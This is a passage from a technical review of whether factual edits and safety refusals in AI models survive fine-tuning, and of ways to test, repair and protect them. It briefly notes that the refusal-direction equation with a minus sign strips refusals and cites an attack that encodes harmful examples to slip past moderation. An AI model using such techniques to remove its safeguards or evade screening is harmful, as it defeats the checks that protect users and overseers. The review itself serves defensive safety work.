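| After training on new data or switching to a new base model | Also about 435 harmful prompts, the same ones for both models, and prompts specific to the business |
| If a failure could cause serious harm, or a smaller test found a drop | Also about 3,000 independent prompts, with people reading a sample of the answers |

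The numbers are for a model that starts with a refusal rate near 95%. For one that starts at 75%, detecting a 20-point fall takes about 90 prompts instead of 50. The developer decides what level of harm justifies the largest test, except where the law sets a threshold.

With ten combinations of language and setting, the minimum test needs 500 answers, which would cost about $4 per model with a judge at the prices above. This test would often miss a five-point drop in any one language.

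## Can a lost edit or safeguard be restored?

Developers can often restore most of a model's lost refusals, sometimes within seconds. However, some repairs make the model refuse harmless requests, and a badly calibrated repair can ruin the model. There is less evidence about restoring lost edits, because the researchers who recommend re-editing do not appear to have tested it.

### Three ways to repair a model

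| Procedure | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run the editing method again | The list of edits and the current weights | Under a minute for UCE, once the targets are set |
| Add back a saved weight difference | Two reference models with the same architecture | Seconds |
| Train again | Safety examples, or the original fine-tuning data | Usually hours |

Rerunning the editing method suits edits but not trained refusals, because it works only for changes that a developer can list one by one. With ROME, the developer measures the new key k∗ and computes a correction from the current matrix W. The correction is proportional to v∗ − Wk∗, which is close to zero if the edit still produces v∗. A developer who saved each v∗ can therefore rerun the entire list, and the edits that survived fine-tuning will barely change.

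This shortcut fails if the later layers have changed so much that v∗ no longer leads to the right answer. ROME then has to search for a new v∗. The developer should also recompute C, because the old C protects the keys that ordinary text produced before fine-tuning. Image edits can take more work. To rebalance pictures of a "CEO", UCE has to generate new test images and adjust its scaling again, because the fine-tuned generator may respond differently to the old values.

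Adding back a saved difference is fast because it skips these measurements, but for the same reason the difference may no longer fit the model. A ROME correction acts only on inputs that resemble the old key, so it does nothing if fine-tuning has turned the key at right angles to the old one. A lost edit is also usually still in the weights, so adding it again would double the old correction.

Restoring refusals poses a similar problem. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, researchers took a refusal direction from the original Llama 2 model and wrote it into one layer of a medical version. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 20% when they used the layer where they had found the direction in the original model, and to 4% when they used the layer where they found refusal in the medical model.

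They also traced the weakened refusal signal to earlier layers. The repaired layer's weights had contributed almost nothing to the weakening, so the repair compensated for damage elsewhere in the model.

Training again avoids the problem of fit because it adjusts the current weights. It can take little data, as when Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples. A developer can also start over from the original model and repeat the fine-tuning with some protection for safety. This requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that downloaded the finished model doesn't have.

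### How a weight patch works

The usual weight patch for refusals starts from a safety task vector, the difference between two versions of a model:

τ = θ_aligned − θ_base

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. The developer then adds a multiple of this vector to the drifted model:

θ_new = θ_drifted + aτ

Suppose safety training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, so its entry in τ is 0.04. If the same weight is 0.47 in the drifted model and a is 0.5, the patch adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and moves the weight to 0.49, without any training or prompts.

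The choice of reference models determines what the patch adds. In SafeTune, Seth and colleagues use the original chat model as θ_base, although it has already had safety training. They obtain θ_aligned by training that model further on human preferences between answers. Their patch therefore adds the effect of extra safety training, which may differ from what fine-tuning removed.

Other methods compare a safe model with a copy that researchers have deliberately trained on harmful answers. This gives a vector that points from the harmful copy to the safe model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training changes a model in some of the same directions as mathematics training, so adding the vector could undo part of what the model learned for its new task.

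### How well do the repairs work?

Seth and colleagues compared a weight patch with two repairs that involve training. One starts again from the original model and repeats the fine-tuning with protection. The other, an unlearning method, trains the drifted model to make harmful answers less likely. The table shows average refusal rates on their seven sets of harmful prompts.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight patch | Protected fine-tuning | Unlearning |
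|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

In the three models that had lost many refusals, the patch recovered between 68% and 84% of the loss, which is impressive for a calculation that takes seconds. The training methods did better, but the comparison is uneven because protected fine-tuning starts from the undamaged original. Each figure is also the best result for its type of repair and comes from a single run. On other model families, several other protective methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, with refusal rates of 22% or less.

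Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more often than the original Llama 3.2. This could be a real improvement, since the original failed to refuse 22% of the harmful prompts. But all seven test sets contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The model that refused 99.1% of them may also refuse a nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal so that she can avoid giving it.

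SafeTune includes a test for this, with 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, but the paper gives no scores for it. The paper also lacks a complete set of ability scores for the two code models, so it is unclear how well they could still program after the repair. Such checks are essential because a repair can damage other abilities. One weight patch, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero, which a test of refusals alone would not have shown.

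### When a patch backfires

The medical assistant from the SafeTune study shows how much the strength of a patch matters. A full-strength patch meant to restore refusals instead lowered the model's refusal rate further, to 13.5%. Its score on four-option medical exam questions fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The patch seems to have damaged the model overall, and some of the answers that did not count as refusals may have been nonsense.

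Seth and colleagues then calibrated three patches separately. RESTA is another method that adds a safety vector. SafeMerge adjusts each layer's weights depending on how well that layer still matches the safety direction.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
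| Task vector, a = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, a = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

The task vector, applied at a fifth of full strength, restored about half of the lost HarmBench refusals and left the exam score almost unchanged. SafeMerge did equally well on HarmBench and better on AdvBench. RESTA barely helped on HarmBench and made the model worse on the other two tests.

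RESTA also made a different medical model less safe in an earlier study. In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to three specialised versions of Llama 3. The share of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 2.0% in the coding model and from 47.1% to 4.2% in the mathematics model, but rose from 8.3% to 23.3% in the medical model, which had lost little safety. RESTA improved the medical model's answers on one of four sets of harmful questions and worsened them on the other three. It also reduced the mathematics model's score on school mathematics from 77.8% to 55.0%, as one might expect if the safety vector shares directions with useful skills.

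Wu and colleagues try to avoid this by matching the patch to the model. They scale the safety vector to a tenth of the length of the whole fine-tuning change, then shrink it further in layers where its main directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning. When they patched only the MLP layers, the medical model gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions and kept its exam score. This suggests that a model with little fine-tuning needs a weaker patch, and that one fixed strength will not suit every model built on the same base.

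A patch can also restore general refusals without fixing the most important problem. In SafeTune's credit-risk assistant, a patch raised the refusal rate on general harmful prompts from 87.5% to 93.5%, higher than before fine-tuning. But the share of biased answers to the discriminatory lending prompts fell only from 95.8% to 91.7%, probably a difference of one answer.

Seth and colleagues then added steering, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights. Strong steering in the later layers, where they had located the problem, made the assistant far less useful. Gentler steering in the early layers worked better, but 83.3% of the lending answers were still biased.

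### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

Two repairs published in November 2026 make a much smaller change than adding a full task vector does. Both take a single direction associated with refusal from the original model and strengthen it in the fine-tuned model.

Han and Takahashi call theirs the Safety Direction Adapter. They find the direction v by subtracting the original model's average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, then change the weights by

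ΔW = λ · vvᵀW

The same equation with a minus sign removes refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used it this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and Glass and colleagues later did the same for their refusal edit. Finding the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The same patch works as an add-on for any model fine-tuned from that model, and the developer can remove it if it causes problems.

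Han and Takahashi tested the patch on public models instead of ones they had fine-tuned themselves. The table shows average scores for eight models based on Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) and four based on Qwen3.5 (27 billion weights). Higher is better in every column.

| Models | Version | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Original | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
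| | Fine-tuned | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| | Patched | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Original | 55.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| | Fine-tuned | 52.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| | Patched | 58.3 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

The patch raised safety above the original level in both groups, but in the larger models it reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points and general ability by 2.5. When these scores are averaged with one for resisting misuse in cyberattacks, the larger models were slightly worse than before the patch. The smaller models' overall average rose by 2.3 points, but three of the eight models got worse.

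These side effects depend partly on which harmless prompts the researchers use to find the direction. In one of the models that got worse, switching to ordinary Alpaca instructions turned an overall loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. On the same Llama models, RESTA matched the new patch's overall gain, but the models were less safe than with the patch and refused fewer harmless requests. SafetyLock, which steers activations, reduced the models' acceptance of harmless requests from 30.0 to 16.2.

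The size of these gains is uncertain. Three judge models scored the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same answers with one judge at a time, some of the safety gains became losses. Their average gain for Llama also includes the base model, which never had the chat model's safety training, so part of that gain is not restored safety.

The other November repair, SPECTRA, tries to act only when a request is harmful. Its developers run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the directions in which a layer's output is most active. A matrix Π keeps only those directions. The repair then changes the weights to

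W′ = W + α · rrᵀΠW

where r is the original model's refusal direction. For an input whose normal output is h, the repaired layer produces h + α(rᵀΠh)r. If h has little in common with the outputs that harmful prompts produce, Πh is small and the output barely changes. A harmful request should get a larger push towards refusal.

The researchers tested SPECTRA on five specialised versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. In each row, lower is better.

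| Model | Harmful requests in its own field | | Automated attack | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | After | Before | After |
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

The Gemma 2 results are excellent, but the attack still succeeded almost half the time against two of the Llama 2 models. Each model also needed its own settings for α and the number of directions in Π, so a developer can't just reuse the paper's values.

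SPECTRA's best result may be that it raised the rate of false refusals by at most 1.3 points on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. SafeMerge raised it by 11 to 19 points in the same models. This casts doubt on SafeMerge's success with SafeTune's medical assistant, for which Seth and colleagues published no false-refusal scores. Alpaca is an easy test, though, because few of its instructions sound dangerous, while a medical or legal assistant has to answer many questions that do.

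### Repairing models that keep changing

A company that fine-tunes its model every month needs a repair it can reuse. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) designed one in *SafeGene*. They weaken a copy of a safe model, then train LoRA matrices that make the copy behave like the safe model again. These matrices become the reusable patch, which they keep only in the layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. For each newly fine-tuned model, they use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer, the strength of the patch there.

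They tested the patch on models from five families, each fine-tuned separately on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% after the repair. The improvement ranged from 4.4 percentage points for Llama 3 to 21.5 for a small Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%.

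A saved difference can sometimes work almost as well without the adjustment. In the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the unadjusted patch reduced harmful answers on one set of prompts from 49.6% to about 36%, and the adjusted patch reduced them to 34.6%. The fine-tuning used only 9,000 examples of a classification or reasoning task, so the model may not have changed enough to need much adjustment.

The absolute rates are less reliable, because the two judges differed widely on how harmful this model was to begin with. After fine-tuning, the main judge rated about 43% of its answers harmful, while a second judge flagged 80 of a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. Both showed an improvement, with the second judge's count falling to 11. Wang, Kou and colleagues also measured accuracy on the new tasks but not refusals of harmless requests.

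More importantly, their experiments don't reproduce the problem that motivated the method. Each of the four tasks starts from a fresh copy of the original model, whereas a company's monthly updates would build on each other. By the tenth update, the weights might have moved much further from the ones the patch was made for.

Another approach is to repair the model during quantization, a step that many developers take anyway. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with 8-bit quantization. It first trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original model, which draws a boundary between the layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. It then chooses the scaling and clipping of the quantized weights to keep activations on harmless prompts close to their old values and to push those on harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the boundary.

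After fine-tuning on data in which 5% of the examples were harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 40.4% of the test prompts. The repair reduced this to 7.9%. In versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 trained on data with 10% harmful examples, the rate fell from above 60% to below 6%. For Llama 2, the repair took 1.4 hours on one processor, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning, and reduced average accuracy by less than a point.

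These tests provide less evidence about ordinary drift. When the Alpaca training data contained no harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the prompts before the repair, so there was little to fix. The largest model tested had nine billion weights, and the main experiments did not measure false refusals. Each repair is also specific to one compressed version of the model, so a company that ships 8-bit and 4-bit versions would have to repair and test each one.

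### Does repeated editing wear a model down?

Re-editing adds a new correction on top of what remains of the old one. In the Space Needle example, fine-tuning moved the key from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.8), and the edited matrix [[0, 0], [1, 1]] stopped giving the answer Paris. ROME's formula, with C again set to the identity, adds [[0, 0], [0.72, −0.96]], which makes the new matrix [[0, 0], [1.72, 0.04]]. For the new key, this matrix returns (0, 1), so the answer is Paris again.

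Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the key (0, 1). The original matrix returns (0, 1) for it, which means Paris, and the first edit leaves this unchanged. The second edit changes the output to (0, 0.04). The model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.04, and another round could change the answer. In a real model, C limits such side effects but doesn't remove them.

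How quickly the damage builds up should depend on how far the keys move. If a fact's key stays where it was, the old and new corrections act on the same inputs and amount to a single edit. If the key moves after every round of fine-tuning, each correction affects a different set of inputs.

One round of LoRA fine-tuning left GPT-J with about 2,900 fewer working edits out of 10,000. If every monthly update had the same effect, the developer would need to make about 35,000 repairs a year, several times the number of original edits.

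*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a "Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis", in which the effects of a local edit spread along fragile directions in the model's internal representations, interfere with unrelated inputs, and eventually cause the model's reasoning to collapse. In experiments that varied the number of edits and the complexity of the facts, methods that edit weights consistently damaged the model's core abilities. A simple system that looked up the new facts in an external store did better in every condition.

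Yang (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, presented at ICLR 2026. Yang argues that researchers had underestimated ordinary training as a way to edit models because they had applied it badly. They trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang's method, LocFT-BF, goes through the whole list of facts repeatedly, as normal fine-tuning does, and changes only MLP weights in the middle and later layers.

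In tests with 3,000 edits, LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in every setting. Yang then tested 100,000 edits and reported that they remained reliable and that the models' general abilities stayed stable. The method also worked on models with up to 72 billion weights, much larger than those in most editing research.

This is evidence that a large number of edits need not ruin a model. But LocFT-BF learns the whole list together, so the result doesn't show that a model can withstand 100,000 edits made one after another. A developer could re-edit a model by running the full list again after each update, but would have to keep a record of every edit. Each rerun would also be another round of fine-tuning, which could itself affect refusals.

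The two papers differ on whether editing weights necessarily harms a model. The ICML paper reports consistent damage, which is hard to reconcile with Yang's stable scores unless the damage depends on the training procedure or appears mainly on harder reasoning tests. Running LocFT-BF repeatedly on the same model, with those harder tests after each round, would help settle this.

### The test that is missing

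He and colleagues recommend re-editing after fine-tuning, and Cheng and colleagues discuss its cost, but neither team appears to have tried it. Their experiments stop after the edited model is fine-tuned. They show that fine-tuning can remove edits, but not whether a second edit works as well as the first or whether a model tolerates ten rounds of fine-tuning and re-editing.

Whether repairs to refusals survive repeated fine-tuning is also an open question, according to Seth and colleagues. Their unlearning repair had the highest refusal rate on the worst-affected model, but it could be fragile, because light fine-tuning brought unlearned behaviour back in earlier work they cite.

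A useful experiment would compare two models after every round. The first would go through the full cycle of editing, fine-tuning and re-editing. The second would go through the same fine-tuning unedited and receive the edits only at the end. If both score the same on efficacy, specificity and general ability, the remains of old edits do no harm. If the first model falls further behind with each round, re-editing does cumulative damage.

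The second model also suggests a way to avoid that problem. A developer who keeps an unedited copy can fine-tune that copy each month and apply the edits once, just before release. The released model then contains only one layer of edits, however many updates there have been. A company that received the model already edited can't do this unless its supplier shares the unedited version and the list of edits.

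Even then, the edits may not work. Cheng and colleagues dropped a DeepSeek model from their study because editing barely worked on it, and heavy fine-tuning might leave other models just as hard to edit. The developer would still have to test the edits after applying them.

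## Can edits be made to last?

Developers can make edits and refusals more likely to survive fine-tuning, but no method tested so far makes them permanent. Freezing layers protects edits best when developers freeze most of the model. Repeating safety examples during fine-tuning has worked best for preserving refusals, and in one study it kept harmful answers below 1% after training on harmless data. Developers can also put a safeguard outside the model's weights, where fine-tuning can't change it.

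### Freezing the edited layers

If fine-tuning damages an edit by changing the edited matrix, the simplest protection is to freeze that matrix. Wen and Zhang tried this in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited layer 1, then fine-tuned only the layers above 10, 20, 30 or 40. The more layers they froze, the more edits survived. When only the layers above 40 could change, the model kept edited facts as well as it kept facts from its original training. In a second test, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time. The model lost the most edits when the five were centred on layer 10.

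Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They used AlphaEdit to write 100 CounterFact facts into layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2, then fine-tuned the model with DoRA. They report that efficacy was 96% before fine-tuning, 98% after training all layers, 72% after training only the unedited layers and 66% after training only the edited ones. On these figures, freezing the edited layers is much worse than freezing nothing. Yet in their introduction they recommend training only the unedited layers to preserve edits, while in their results section they find no benefit from doing so.

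Most of the conflict comes from the control scores, which someone apparently copied from GPT2-XL. According to the paper's appendix, Llama 2's scores for the same 100 edits were 100% before fine-tuning and 61% after DoRA on all layers. The table uses these scores instead of the copied ones.

| Layers trained | 100 edits, as reported | 100 edits, corrected | 1,000 edits, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
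| None | 96% | 100% | 99.1% |
| All | 98% | 61% | 56.9% |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 66% | 57.8% |
| Only the unedited layers | 72% | 72% | 60.3% |

With the right controls, freezing the edited layers helps a little. It preserves 11 more edits out of 100 and 34 more out of 1,000, but either gain could be due to chance. The benefit is clearer on reworded questions, where the success rate rises from 49.5% to 64% with 100 edits and from 43% to 54% with 1,000. Training only the edited layers does slightly better on those questions, so part of the benefit may come from training fewer layers.

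The results for GPT-J are less encouraging. With 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, efficacy was 90% after training all layers, 86% after training only the unedited layers, and 96% after training only the edited layers. Training only the edited layers may have preserved more edits because the model learned less. It averaged 41% on its new tasks, compared with 67% after training all layers.

The two studies also froze different parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues froze five of Llama 2's 32 layers, which kept the edited matrices fixed but let changes in earlier layers alter the keys. Wen and Zhang froze every layer up to and beyond the edit. If they also froze the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, then the edited matrix received the same key as before fine-tuning and returned the same output.

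Even that did not preserve every edit. The edit was in layer 1, so freezing only the first ten layers should have protected its output, yet more edits survived when Wen and Zhang froze 40. Changes in later layers must have stopped some edited outputs from producing the right answer. Repeating the Llama 2 experiment with the first 8, 16 and 24 layers frozen would show whether the same holds for a larger model with many edits.

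Wen and Zhang had to train for longer when they froze more layers, and they warn that freezing limits what a model can learn. Freezing the edited layers of Llama 2 lowered its average score on the new tasks only slightly with 100 edits (from 80.2% to 79.2%), but by much more with 1,000 (from 80.0% to 73.0%).

Freezing layers also doesn't suit every editing method. MALMEN's edits survived best in most of Wen and Zhang's tests, but the method changes the last six layers of GPT-2 XL. Freezing everything up to and including those layers would leave nothing to fine-tune.

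### Choosing a sturdier editing method

For image models, He and colleagues recommend UCE over ReFACT to developers who want their edits to last, although they tested the two methods on different kinds of edits. The result may also depend on which part of the model they fine-tuned, since UCE edits the image generator and ReFACT edits the text encoder. The paper says in one place that LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder, and in another that the text encoder was frozen. In either case, fine-tuning may have changed the weights edited by one method but not those edited by the other. A fair test would make the same edits with both methods, then fine-tune the whole model.

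He and colleagues also recommend DreamBooth or LoRA as gentler forms of fine-tuning. Their version of DreamBooth should not affect a prompt that doesn't contain the newly learned word. Yet the unedited model's score for "lawyer" went from 0.45 to 0.62 after DreamBooth. A shift that large where none was expected suggests the scores are too noisy to rank the other fine-tuning methods. DreamBooth still makes sense for teaching a model one object, but not a whole subject.

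The evidence on language models is better, but it doesn't favour one method in every case. The table shows the efficacy of edits on CounterFact before and after LoRA fine-tuning in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

| Model and number of edits | MEMIT before | MEMIT after | AlphaEdit before | AlphaEdit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT2-XL, 1,000 | 93.4% | 78.4% | 100% | 89.3% |
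| GPT2-XL, 10,000 | 79.2% | 62.1% | 92.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2, 10,000 | 87.0% | 70.2% | 87.4% | 37.9% |

AlphaEdit does better in the first two rows and MEMIT in the last two. Which method does better also depends on the form of fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL, 92.6% of 1,000 MEMIT edits still worked, but only 21.9% of AlphaEdit's did, about the same as in a model with no edits. A developer who doesn't know how customers will fine-tune GPT2-XL therefore has good reason to choose MEMIT, even though AlphaEdit does better with LoRA at 1,000 edits.

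Raising the probability a model assigns to an edited answer does not seem to be enough to make the edit last. In Wen and Zhang's tests with ROME, the edited answers had an average probability above 99%, much higher than that of the answers to unedited facts, but they still faded faster. Wen and Zhang suggest that facts from the original training last because they appeared in many phrasings, whereas an edit often uses only one. They also found that MEMIT, which they used to write ten facts at a time, kept fewer edits than ROME, which they used to write one at a time.

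An editing method that used many varied sentences per fact would test this explanation. It would take longer than a single algebraic correction, but it could still be less work than repeating the edit after every update.

### Fine-tuning before editing

Fine-tuning an unedited copy and editing it last keeps the fine-tuning from undoing the edits, and may also improve the fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues compared edited and unedited models after the same training, and the edited model did worse on the new tasks in 122 of 144 cases. In the worst case, Llama 2 averaged 79.9% after LoRA without edits, but 36.1% when it had first been given 100 AlphaEdit edits. Most of the other losses were far smaller, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

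Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and Zhang tested editing after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the edits would damage what the model has just learned. Editing last also doesn't help the publisher of an open model, whose customers fine-tune it after release.

### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Other methods let every layer learn but restrict the changes. SafeLoRA, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as a safety subspace. After ordinary LoRA training, it calculates the part of each weight update that lies in this subspace. If that part differs too much from the full update, SafeLoRA keeps only that part.

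In a simplified example with two weights, safety training moves the model in the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning then adds (0.6, 0.8). The part of this update in the safety subspace is (0.6, 0), and the cosine similarity between the full update and that part is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the similarity falls below it, so SafeLoRA replaces the update with (0.6, 0).

This rule can miss harmful updates. An update of (−1, 0) would exactly reverse the safety training, but SafeLoRA leaves it unchanged because it lies entirely in the subspace and so has a similarity of 1. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments raise a related concern, since the part of a harmful update that lay in such a subspace was especially harmful.

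A different approach treats the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting. Researchers in continual learning study how a model can learn a new task without forgetting old ones, and Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied several of their methods to refusals. The most reliable was Dark Experience Replay, or DER. Before fine-tuning, DER stores some harmful prompts with the safe model's logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

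loss on the new data + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

where z is the stored set of scores for a harmful prompt x, f(x) is the current set, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Suppose the safe model scored "Sorry" at 4 and "Sure" at 1, and the fine-tuned model now scores both at 3. The squared difference is 1 + 4 = 5, so training pushes the scores back towards the refusal.

Alssum and colleagues gave a Llama 2 base model safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. They repeated some of the tests with data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers, averaged over three test sets. EWC and A-GEM are two other continual-learning methods.

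| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| SafeLoRA | not tested | not tested | not tested | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
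| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

DER almost eliminated the damage with few stored examples. It used 250 safety examples for the mathematics and film-review tasks and 500 for code. With 50, the rate of harmful answers after training on the partly harmful mathematics data was only 3.5%. It also worked on other model families, reducing harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% in a Mistral model and from 78.8% to 4.0% in a Gemma model.

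DER made Llama 2 slightly worse at the new tasks. After training on harmless data, the model solved 22.0% of the mathematics problems instead of 24.8%. False refusals were a larger problem. After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Models trained with another method, Learning without Forgetting, refused at most 3% of those harmless prompts. The method keeps the model's final internal states on the new data close to those of the safe model, rather than storing safety examples. With 10% harmful data, these models gave harmful answers only 2.1% to 4.3% of the time across the three tasks. But with 20% harmful data in the mathematics task, the rate jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. Learning without Forgetting might be a reasonable choice for a developer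 who trusts the training data, but not for a company that accepts uploads from strangers.

These experiments probably make fine-tuning look more dangerous than it usually is. Harmless mathematics training led to harmful answers to two thirds of the prompts in them, but it lowered the refusal rates of SafeTune's four models by at most 5.6 points. Alssum and colleagues' model had much lighter safety training than a commercial chat model, so it may have been easier both to damage and to protect.

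### Do fixed limits work?

EWC, short for elastic weight consolidation, estimates once how important each weight is to the model's safety, then adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and θᵢ,safe is its value before fine-tuning. If the curvature theory of Springer and colleagues is right, a fixed limit like this can fail because training turns towards sensitive directions as it proceeds. A-GEM instead compares the direction of each training step with one calculated from stored safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the step.

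After mathematics training, the model gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the prompts with EWC and 0.9% with A-GEM. The curvature theory predicts this difference, but it could have other causes, because EWC also ignores interactions between weights and its result depends on the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty might reduce the harmful answers, but it could also further lower the model's score on a coding test, which EWC had already reduced from 20.7% to 8.5%.

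A-GEM was weaker when the fine-tuning data was deliberately harmful. The new examples and the safety examples then require opposite answers, and the rate of harmful answers rose to between 7% and 17%.

Protective methods also work better on some models than on others. Several that Seth and colleagues tested barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning in some model families. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that published results are hard to compare. The original studies of SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, differed in the layers they trained, the training settings, the harmful questions and the judge models. A developer can't assume that the method with the best published score will work best on a new model.

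Most of these methods also change the training, so whoever does the fine-tuning has to cooperate. SafeLoRA is easier to adopt because it needs only the weights, but someone still has to apply it. The publisher of an open model can recommend such a method but can't make customers use it.

None of these studies used DER to protect factual edits, although it should be easy to try. A developer could store the edited questions with the edited model's scores and repeat them during fine-tuning. With 10,000 edits, the stored set would be larger than some of the fine-tuning datasets in Alssum and colleagues' study, so the developer might have to repeat only a sample or the most important edits.

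### Keeping the safeguard outside the model

An edit memory stores corrections separately from the main model. In SERAC, one of the methods that Wen and Zhang describe, a classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the main model answers.

Suppose a hospital's edit memory contains a new maximum dose for a drug. If the hospital fine-tunes the main model on its own records, questions about that dose will still go to the second model, which has not changed. Wen and Zhang did not include memory methods in their experiments, so this durability is inferred from the design rather than tested.

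The weak point is now the classifier. If the hospital starts serving patients in Portuguese, an English-trained classifier may miss their questions, and the main model will give the old dose. The same could happen when nobody asks about the dose directly, for example when the assistant drafts a treatment plan. Anyone who downloads only the main model's weights gets none of the corrections.

Filters for harmful content work similarly. A separate program checks each prompt or answer and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter, but it does change the outputs the filter checks. This may be why Stable Diffusion's filter stopped blocking images from He and colleagues' edited model after full fine-tuning and DoRA. They think the filter failed to trigger when it should have, but the images may instead have become less explicit. The new anime style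 alone can't explain the change, because the filter still blocked images from the unedited model after the same fine-tuning.

A company may also want to fine-tune the filter, perhaps to match its own content policy. But *When Safety Geometry Collapses* showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can stop a guard model from refusing anything at all. A company that relied on the filter alone would then have no safeguard, even though nobody had changed the main model.

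Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but it depends on them more than a filter or a memory does, because developers usually calculate the correction from a particular model's activations. Fine-tuning can change those activations, so developers may need to recalculate the correction.

Providers that offer fine-tuning as a service can combine several protections: screening a customer's data, repeating safety examples during training, testing the result and filtering the finished model's answers. Alssum and colleagues designed their experiments for this kind of service, where the provider controls the training and the customer supplies only the data. But screening can fail. Alssum and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that encodes harmful examples to get them past moderation. And if the provider lets customers download the finished weights, it can no longer filter the answers or control later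 training.

### Less re-editing, but not much less checking

A more durable safeguard reduces the number of models a developer has to repair, but does less to reduce the number it has to test. Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of fine-tuned models that lose their refusals from 40% to 5%. A firm with 50 models would then expect to repair two or three instead of 20, but it would still have to test all 50 to find them.

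Ruling out a given failure rate in a model takes as many test prompts after DER as after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with methods that repeat safety examples also need a test for false refusals.

An edit memory comes closest to making a check unnecessary. If the memory, its classifier and its second model are unchanged, earlier tests of their combined answers remain valid however much the main model changes. The developer then needs to check only whether the classifier recognises new users' questions, and whether the main model contradicts the stored facts when it answers on its own.

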